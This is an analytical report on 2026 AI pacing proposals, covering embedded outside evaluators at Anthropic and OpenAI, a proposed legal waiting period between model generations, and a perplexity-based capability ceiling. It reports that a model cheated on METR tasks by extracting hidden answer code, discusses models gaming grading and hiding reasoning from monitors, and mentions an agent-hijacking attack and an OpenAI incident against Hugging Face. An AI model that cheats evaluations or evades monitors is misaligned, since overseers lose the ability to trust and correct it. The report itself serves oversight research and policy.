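Some signatories would go further. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, prefers pacing to a pause but argued in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. If he is right, governments cannot enforce a limit on the pace of progress until someone finds a way to measure it, whereas a ban on training above a fixed amount of computing power would at least be simple to define. In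 November Amodei tried to specify what the law should limit.

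## September to December 2026: outside evaluators inside the companies

Any agreement to slow down needs someone to check that the companies are keeping it. Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise about pace. Before September, outsiders had mostly tested models after training, in the last days before release.

### Tests just before release

Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice of a test. SecureBio's four business days with Astra were at the short end. The developer decides what access to give and usually checks the results for confidential information before anyone publishes them. The public often sees only the developer's summary in a system card.

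In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR remote access to the finished model, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited reasoning, and answered questions about its safety practices. METR wanted to measure the longest software tasks the model could complete half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR (2026) had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours of human work if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider either figure reliable.

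METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says it did not change its conclusions after their review, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the test as "robust formal oversight".

### What evaluators can learn from inside

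METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6's bad behaviour was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. A better-behaved successor could be harder to judge. If the developer keeps training the next model until its monitors stop catching it cheating, the model may have stopped cheating, or it may have learned to cheat in ways the monitors don't detect. A test of the finished model might give the same good result in both cases.

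Evaluators inside the company could compare copies of the model saved at different stages of training, find out what the training rewarded, and try to fool the monitors. METR concluded that a test just before release could not settle the question.

Embedded evaluators could also watch how a company uses its newest models in its own research before releasing them, and check whether the company keeps its promises. A safety framework may require a certain test before training continues, but only someone who can read the company's records or talk to its staff can tell whether the company ran it.

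After an incident, evaluators who are already inside a company could start work at once. METR and Redwood Research had to negotiate access to investigate OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, and got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had noticed gaps. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, as writing that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An embedded team would have had just as much to read, but could have asked for the missing transcripts sooner.

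OpenAI had already tried a form of embedding between 21 July and 11 August, when METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers could study internal code and question some technical staff, but worked under escort on computers that stayed in the building. They found several new weaknesses in the monitoring system. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary in October, and the researchers could not reveal what OpenAI had removed from it.

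### The comparison with bank supervisors

According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic repeated Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors in October, pointing out that examiners stationed in the largest banks look for risks before those risks harm the public.

In the United States, a federal agency such as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency employs these examiners and decides where to send them. The banks pay for supervision through compulsory fees, but a bank that dislikes its examiners can't withhold the money or replace them. The agencies can also act on what examiners find. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing until it improved its risk management, and kept the limit in place for seven years.

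Anthropic chose METR itself, and no law would stop it from ending the arrangement. As Karpf pointed out, a nonprofit evaluator can only report what it finds. The comparison therefore holds for the evaluators' daily access, but not for how they are appointed or what powers they have. Amodei does, however, want governments to require every frontier company to embed evaluators.

Anthropic's arrangement also involves fewer people than bank supervision does. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs contrasted the six researchers with the rotating teams that examine large banks. He expects METR's staff to use most of their capacity just keeping up with internal documents.

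METR can publish its findings, which gives it one advantage over bank examiners, whose findings are confidential by law. But publicity is also METR's only means of pressure, so every redaction weakens oversight more than it would in banking, where the regulator can read the full report and act on it in private.

### Anthropic's three levels of access

Anthropic has sorted its evaluators into three levels. At the lowest level, an evaluator studies a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is at this level, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator at the top level, and it also gets access similar to an employee's.

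Anthropic's staff may talk to the six METR researchers much as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. According to Reuters, the exclusions are customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models' networks. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

The first two exclusions seem reasonable. The third could matter more, because a new design might make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Even so, the access comes close to what Amodei promised. He described it as "ongoing", so METR should be able to track a problem from one model to the next.

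Accenture's role is less convincing. When Anthropic announced the partnership, it was still working out what Faculty, Accenture's AI business, could see and how it would report. Accenture also helps Anthropic sell its tools to other businesses. A firm with that much to gain from Claude's success is an odd choice to look for Claude's faults, and neither company's announcement mentioned the conflict. Anthropic itself says an evaluator needs financial and operational independence, expertise, enough access and freedom to publish.

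METR later published reviews of two sections of the August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November, according to its own list of its work. It had been reviewing such reports for a year before it got employee-like access. In May METR (2026) published two versions of a review of Anthropic's February risk report, and explained how they differed, because it expected Anthropic to change the report. Outside reviewers can therefore influence what a company tells the public even without formal powers.

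In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also listed them as one of five elements he wants in federal law.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, about nine weeks after Altman's promise, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations.

| Assessor | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff it may speak to |
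| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | One training run; a second, broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training, to find and correct faults | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

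OpenAI offered the outside evaluators some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved copies of models, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and OpenAI intends to follow it with about eight more in early 2027, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

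Apollo's terms are the most detailed. It will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The rule for employees' statements is stricter. If an engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a safety test, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions, but cannot disclose what the engineer said.

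Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where staff talk to each other. thezvi added that none of the assessors would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is the first task on Amodei's list.

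Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack until OpenAI fired him and two other safety researchers. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. According to thezvi, OpenAI said it fired the three for improperly sharing information while working with outsiders on safety. Even if OpenAI was right to fire them, their former colleagues will probably be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

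OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, argued that the assessors have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for their questions.

Her argument fairly defends four specialised studies, which could well find serious faults, but it doesn't justify the promise. An employee can notice something unexpected and ask a colleague about it, whereas OpenAI's assessors investigate questions agreed with the company beforehand. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment than the one it got.

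### Google DeepMind

Google signed the White House accord, but Google DeepMind does not appear to have announced an embedded team by early December.

Google had already taken part in a METR pilot in February and March 2026, along with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, which studied the risk that AI agents inside the companies might slip out of control. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. Google was therefore willing to share sensitive information for a limited study, which makes its silence about embedding evaluators harder to explain by secrecy alone.

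### Trade secrets

In September Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI supported "editorial independence" a few days later. Yet as recently as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators published, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators might take secrets to a rival. The precautions under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring an evaluator from working at two companies at once.

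Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that the evaluators it already knew had control over their own methods and conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it removes only confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it has made major redactions. Anthropic announced its terms with METR ten days after the date Reuters gave, and by then they were more open.

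In November thezvi judged that neither company had fully delivered employee-like access, because even a developer with good intentions has intellectual property to protect. The shortfall is much more serious at OpenAI, where the limits cover people and subjects as well as technical secrets.

Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks and let it interview staff for a report on how fast the company is improving its models. METR concluded that progress had roughly doubled in a year, probably mostly because AI was helping. But Anthropic removed some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, as METR acknowledged in a passage thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

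Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued in his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that explaining the speed-up would help others go faster and so increase the danger. He added that the study had begun before the embedding programme and was separate from it.

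McCandlish's reason is serious, but it also suits Anthropic commercially, and outsiders can't tell which motive led to a particular redaction. Someone who does not compete with Anthropic could read the full text and say whether the redactions were necessary. METR can do part of this by criticising redactions in general terms. A government body would be better placed because it could also act on what it read.

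### CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute

Two public bodies, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, already do some of this work. In 2024, under earlier names, they carried out their first joint test of a model before its release, on an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model completed 36% of the apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, and the testers could get it to give answers it should have refused, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*.

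The institutes can also find faults in products. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that in 2025 CAISI found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI first thought an attacker could not exploit them, but it then combined them with a method for hijacking the AI agent itself and took control of the agent's session in about half of its attempts. An attacker could have used this to impersonate the user on other websites.

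Governments fund both institutes, but the institutes still rely on developers' goodwill for access because their agreements with the companies are voluntary. Neither is among the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have named.

CAISI and the UK institute would be natural recipients for reports that the public cannot see in full, though CAISI would need more stable leadership first. METR says it partners with the UK institute and belongs to a consortium set up around CAISI's predecessor.

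### Five conditions for independence

Conrad Stosz, a former government evaluator who heads governance at Transluce, questioned in September how assessors inside a laboratory would get meaningful access and still keep their independence and credibility, Voice of Sikkim reported. Seven weeks later, Transluce agreed to become one of OpenAI's assessors. Stosz may still have had doubts, since evaluators can't learn anything if they refuse imperfect terms.

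The pressure on METR and Redwood did not depend on threats from OpenAI. They stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack, but said the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

Independence therefore depends on five conditions as well as the evaluators' honesty. Someone other than the developer should appoint the evaluators, and they should not need the developer's money. They should be able to examine whatever they choose and publish what they find, and someone should have to act on serious findings. The ratings below apply these conditions, with American bank examiners for comparison. "Unclear" means that the known terms do not show whether a condition is met.

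| Arrangement | Appointment | Funding | Access | Publication | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | No | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | No |
| Accenture at Anthropic | No | No | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | No | Unclear | Partly | No | No |
| METR at OpenAI | No | Mostly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Apollo at OpenAI | No | Unclear | Partly | Partly | No |
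| Transluce at OpenAI | No | Unclear | Partly | Partly | No |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | No | Unclear | Unclear | Partly | No |
| CAISI and the UK institute | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Bank examiners | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

METR gets "mostly" for funding because it is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies. It secured commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. But the companies let it use their models for free, which METR admits is a reason to stay on good terms with them. It has also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some of their staff, and that some of its people have close personal relationships with company employees. Robin Bloomfield, a British specialist in testing critical systems, told NPR that people with the necessary skills have usually met during their careers, so a law banning all such ties might leave few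 qualified evaluators.

The way evaluators are appointed would be easier to change. In its June framework, Anthropic suggested that the government might assign evaluators at random, but Anthropic and OpenAI still choose theirs. Governor Newsom signed the two California bills on assessors and auditors that OpenAI had endorsed. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who worked on both bills, has pointed out that evaluators still sign contracts with the companies they examine, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether the state should require the most powerful developers to have embedded evaluators.

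None of the AI arrangements requires anyone to act on an evaluator's finding, and the White House accord has no penalties. But under SB 53, California's Attorney General can seek a fine if an evaluator reveals that a company broke its published safety framework. ITPro reported that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state called a loss of control in 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face attack.

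Lawsuits like this one give an evaluator's findings more force, but they also give companies another reason to limit what evaluators see and publish. A legal duty to grant access would reduce that incentive, because companies could no longer avoid bad findings by inviting fewer evaluators.

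## November 2026: a waiting period and limits on capability

An evaluator inside a company can check whether the company keeps to a limit, but in September neither Amodei nor Altman said what the limit should be. Both were more specific on 30 November. Amodei proposed a law to restrict how soon one model may help build the next. Within hours, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on a limit to how far AI may surpass people.

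### A law to slow the loop

Amodei outlined five elements of a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. He had already proposed outside testing and embedded evaluators, but this law would give regulators wider powers. Under Anthropic's June framework, an agency could restrict only releases and models already in use. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI* that a company would now have to assess the risks each time it began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and that regulators could block the training. The law would also set capability thresholds that no developer could pass without matching gains in safety and security.

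The most original element is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. After training a model with significantly greater capabilities, a company could not use it to make future frontier models more capable until the period ended. A qualified agency could later make the wait much longer.

Amodei had to draw a line somewhere in the range of ways AI can help build AI. At one end, AI companies have for years used models for routine jobs, such as writing code to filter training data. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, without any person intervening or understanding the result. Amodei calls this "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) in a passage quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He says AI isn't capable of it yet but may be soon, and that no company should try it. Freedom Bunker's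 *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

A waiting period is fairly simple to enforce, because a regulator would mainly need to know when a company finished training a model and when that model first worked on capability research. The regulator would not have to judge how much of that research the AI did by itself.

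Dean Ball favors a different limit in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, which gives his own views and not OpenAI's. He supports laws against letting AI control the development of its successors with little or no human oversight, but he worries that fear of this outcome will lead to rules that treat any use of AI to improve AI as dangerous. Amodei's wait would stop a new model from helping even researchers who supervise its every step. That is a real drawback, but it is temporary, and Ball's rule would require someone to decide how much supervision is enough.

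### How much time a wait would add

Suppose a developer takes 120 days to get from one finished model to the next when its staff use the newest model throughout, and they work 1.5 times as fast with that model as with the previous one. If they had to wait 60 days before using the newest model, they could carry on with the previous one and do 40 days' worth of work in that time. The wait would lengthen the cycle by only 20 days, to 140 days, compared with 180 days if the staff could do nothing until it ended.

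| Wait | Cycle if all work stops | Cycle if the old model helps | Most generations possible in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | 120 days | No limit |
| 14 days | 134 days | About 125 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 180 days | 140 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 210 days | 150 days | 4 |

Working during the wait could cancel even this effect. Suppose 60 of the 120 days go on a training run whose length depends on the chips, so a more capable assistant can't shorten it. If the company designed that run with the old model and started it as soon as the wait began, a wait of 14 or 60 days would be over by the time the company needed the new model. A 90-day wait would delay the rest of the work by at most 30 days.

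The last column of the table matters more if AI keeps shortening the cycle. Suppose each new model halved the time needed for the next, from 120 days to 60, then 30, then 15. Four generations would take 225 days, and the fifth would take about a week. A shortage of chips would probably slow this down in practice, but a legal 60-day wait would stop it, because no model could help build its successor until it was 60 days old. A developer could alternate between two projects to finish models more often, but each project would still have to wait.

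So a waiting period would probably have little effect on development at today's speed but greatly slow the runaway process that Amodei fears most. This also limits what it can achieve, because with a 60-day wait the developer in this example could still go twice as fast as it does now.

### Anthropic's 14 days and six weeks

Anthropic has started with a shorter waiting period of its own. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time.

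Safety and security staff may use the new model from the first day. This exemption makes sense because the wait is meant to let safety work catch up, and a better model can help with that. But safety and capability research overlap. A tool that finds mistakes in a model's reasoning helps people supervise that model and choose better training examples for the next one. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic itself decides which projects are exempt. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge this, but he does not say that anyone checks the 14 days or keeps a public record of what the model worked on. METR's team at Anthropic might have enough access to do so.

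The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the offer is almost worthless. He calculates that if six more generations of Claude separate today's models from one that nobody can stop, waiting 14 days for each would delay that model by 84 days. By the same arithmetic, the waits that Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by between 360 and 540 days. Häggström argues that a company that might destroy the world should delay that outcome whatever its rivals do.

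Anthropic would probably answer that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited 90 days alone could lose its lead. But if the old model can do much of the work in the meantime, the company would lose much less than 90 days. Anthropic could probably wait longer than 14 days without giving up its position, and legislators would also learn more from a 60-day trial about the burden their rule would impose.

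Anthropic has separately postponed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights against theft and to improve its alignment, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, describes some of the work:

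- Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.
- It set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.
- It had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

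Outsiders never saw the original November date, so they can't confirm the length of the delay. However, Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to the business. Tech Trenches, which is otherwise scornful of the company, accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

### OpenAI's ceiling

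In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's two leaders, argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. They therefore wanted limits on "how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and as people became more capable. Developers would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

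Amodei's waiting period would slow the growth of AI capability without setting a maximum. Altman and Brockman proposed a limit on capability itself, which developers could approach at any speed. The proposals are most similar on thresholds, since both would make further progress depend on proven safeguards. Amodei would have an agency enforce the thresholds by law, whereas Altman and Brockman wrote of standards that developers establish together.

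That choice raises the antitrust problem that led Amodei to ask for a waiver in September. The American law firm Holland & Knight writes in *AI Pacing Agreements* that existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. So OpenAI's limits would probably also need help from Congress, or at least from the government.

In a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces, Altman wrote that limiting superintelligence was not a natural idea for him to be excited about, and that he loves technological acceleration but loves people more. He called the limit a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. He thought monitoring and alignment would constrain progress first, but that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people it wanted AI to become.

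### Perplexity as a yardstick

A ceiling on capability requires a way to measure it, and OpenAI suggests using perplexity together with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for perplexity in late November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

In pretraining, a developer teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Perplexity measures how well the finished model does this on text it has not seen. If a text has n tokens, and the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ to the tokens that actually came next, then:

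perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

In this example, a model predicts the sentence "Dogs chase the ball", with each word counted as one token. It gives "Dogs" a probability of 1/16. Then, given the words before each one, it gives "chase" 1/4, "the" 1/2 and "ball" 1/2. The product of these probabilities is 1/256. The fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words. A model that predicted every word with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

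Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which is 1.39 in this example. On OpenAI's main test data, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 by this measure, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and the company's recent models have scored below 0.8. The differences are small, but Pachocki writes that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. He thinks AI might make a similar burst of discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027, and he doubts that safety research could keep up.

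His evidence shows that OpenAI's models have become more capable as they have become better at prediction, but not that a model's prediction score can be used to forecast its abilities. As thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the models were also improving in many other ways over the same period. Pachocki himself says that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score.

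#### Comparing companies

Pachocki concedes that companies' scores are hard to compare because the companies train and test their models on different data. OpenAI's figures measure how well its models predict its own internal code, which it can't reasonably share with every competitor.

Companies also split text into tokens in different ways. Suppose another company's model gives "Dogs chase the ball" the same overall probability, 1/256, but splits the sentence into eight tokens instead of four. Its perplexity is then 2 (the eighth root of 256) instead of 4, although it predicted the sentence no better.

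Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has suggested fixing the second problem by dividing by the amount of text instead of the number of tokens. The probability of 1/256 corresponds to 8 bits, and the sentence is 19 bytes long, so both models would score about 0.42 bits per byte. Microsoft has also shown that two companies can compare scores if they cooperate. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 model, which splits text the same way as OpenAI's, on OpenAI's data. MAI-2 scored 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

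#### What the score misses

Perplexity mainly measures what a model gained from pretraining. A model can solve much harder problems if it writes out a long chain of reasoning first, but Pachocki acknowledges that this does not lower its perplexity. thezvi observes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although almost three years separate them and the later model was far more capable. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of the progress OpenAI made in that time.

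Some of any text is unpredictable, so the score has a floor, but nobody knows what it is, either. As models approach that floor, smaller improvements in the score will mean larger gains in ability, so a limit might need to become increasingly precise.

The score also doesn't directly compare models with people, so it is an odd basis for a limit relative to people. Current models probably predict code better than any person could, yet people still do some programming work better. Somebody would have to decide what score counts as too far ahead of people.

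A limit would also give companies a new reason to distort test results. They usually want their models to score well, but a company close to the limit would want its model to score worse, and could choose test data on which the model does badly. Any enforceable limit would therefore need outside testers to run the test themselves, using data the developer had not chosen.

### Why monitoring would come first

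Altman and Brockman want the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on "monitorability", meaning how well people can see what a model is doing and why. They say models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

The best current method of monitoring a model depends on reading its written reasoning. If a model that is supposed to fix a bug writes that it will delete the failing test instead, a second model can flag this. But Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that, according to Brockman, this may stop working well because advanced models could do more of their computation without writing it down. The second model would then have a reasonable-looking answer to check, but very little of the reasoning behind it.

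Most other safeguards depend on monitoring. Pachocki expects models to notice more often that they are being tested, the problem Dan Selsam raised, and testers can allow for this only if they can see when it happens. Monitoring also matters if alignment has failed, because people can stop a model only if they notice what it is doing. OpenAI had experience of this from the attack on Hugging Face.

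Pachocki would therefore tie the first limit to a concrete achievement, such as a successor to monitoring written reasoning. This is a better condition than a date, because a fixed delay can pass without anyone solving the problem. Deciding when a successor works is difficult, though. Testers could plant known misbehaviour and measure how much of it the monitor catches, but they can't plant kinds they haven't thought of.

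### What remains open

| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| What would the rule limit? | How soon a model may help improve the next one, and progress past capability thresholds | How far AI exceeds people, and progress past capability thresholds |
| Where is the line? | 60 to 90 days for the wait; an agency would set the thresholds | No figure; perplexity and other tests would help to set one |
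| Who checks? | Government or licensed testers, with evaluators inside the companies | Not specified |
| What is the penalty? | An agency could block training or release; the penalty for breaking the wait is unsettled | None proposed |
| What has the company done so far? | Adopted a 14-day wait and delayed one training run | Published its perplexity scores |

Amodei gives numbers but does not define "significantly greater capabilities", the condition that would trigger the wait. A company might therefore improve its models in small steps, none of them significant, and never have to wait. To prevent this, the law could compare each model with the last one that had completed a wait, not with its immediate predecessor. The law would still need a measure of capability. Anthropic prefers tests of particular abilities to perplexity, but thezvi complains that the company has not named a concrete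 alternative.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, thinks the regulator is the weakest part of Amodei's plan because Amodei does not explain who would control the officials with the power to stop a model. Anthropic's June framework had partly addressed this objection by including court review and a short list of permitted grounds for stopping a model. Such protections would matter more if regulators could block training, because a company would have no finished model to use as evidence in court. Amodei would limit his plan to companies near the frontier, which would partly address David Sacks's objection about small custom models.

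OpenAI's proposal has larger gaps, with no number, timetable or enforcement body. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment. Without a test for when control is at risk, outsiders could not tell whether a company had broken that commitment. OpenAI said shared standards were necessary because it had paused training in September, at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether its rivals were as careful. Publishing its scores at least began to address that problem and gave competitors useful information.

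### Statements from Google DeepMind and Microsoft

In a shorter statement the same day, Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on human control of AI. He said he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right", VandeHei and Allen report.

Burnham had told a parliamentary committee about a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute. In it, the institute warned, with a great deal of uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, he wants the G20 to agree on a pact in 2027, while Britain leads the group. Its principles would include transparency and independent verification. He admitted that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November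 2027. Hassabis has therefore backed a principle that almost nobody opposes, a year before governments are due to agree on what it requires. His July plan for a standards body was much more specific.

Suleyman told Axios that week that "there is no path forward without regulation". He did not endorse Amodei's waiting period. He went further than the other leaders on perplexity, because Microsoft published its own score.

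The effect of a waiting period on Google is hard to predict, because the company has given conflicting accounts of how much AI is speeding up its work. In October Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The laboratory attributed an unusually good result for one Gemini 4 model to more computing power and investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, The News International reported. Google executive Logan Kilpatrick had spoken of "early signs" of it in September.

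Both accounts could be true if the change was very recent, or if Kavukcuoglu was using the term for ordinary help with research. If the October account still holds, Google would lose little by waiting 60 days. If AI has become a major cause of its progress, it would lose more, but the reason to impose a wait would also be stronger. Outsiders cannot tell which is true without a study like METR's at Anthropic.

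### The case for a longer slowdown

Several researchers thought even Amodei's full proposal would be too weak. Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI called the waiting periods "too fast" and said progress could still accelerate dramatically under the proposal, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The arithmetic supports Yoon if developers take longer than 60 to 90 days over each model.

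*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) gives the fuller version of the argument made by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States would need an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they had to.

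Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes that developers can build it safely. Waits of a few months per model could give researchers a useful part of the time they need to make advanced AI reliably safe if they need one more year, but would only postpone the danger if they need ten. Neither Amodei nor Lifland can prove how long this research will take, but it would do much more harm if Amodei has underestimated the time than if Lifland is wrong.

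Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further than Lifland. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until federal rules were in place. OpenAI's limit on capability, by contrast, could keep rising.

In November, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" in the next three years, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. A model that has learned to do this might also pass the safety tests at either company's threshold without being safe. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project similarly fear that if models are judged one at a time, companies could carry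 on as dangerously as before with an official "stamp of approval", because nobody can reliably tell what dangers a model will pose later.

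## How far conduct has matched the statements

Until a law exists, the November proposal from Altman and Brockman depends on developers keeping promises to one another. Developers have made written promises about safety since 2023, and researchers have begun to check them.

### Three attempts to keep score

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the fifteen companies that signed the 2023 commitments and Apple, which joined in July 2024. The team turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect threats from its own staff. Two researchers answered each question separately, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They disagreed on about a quarter of the answers, which the whole team settled.

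The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

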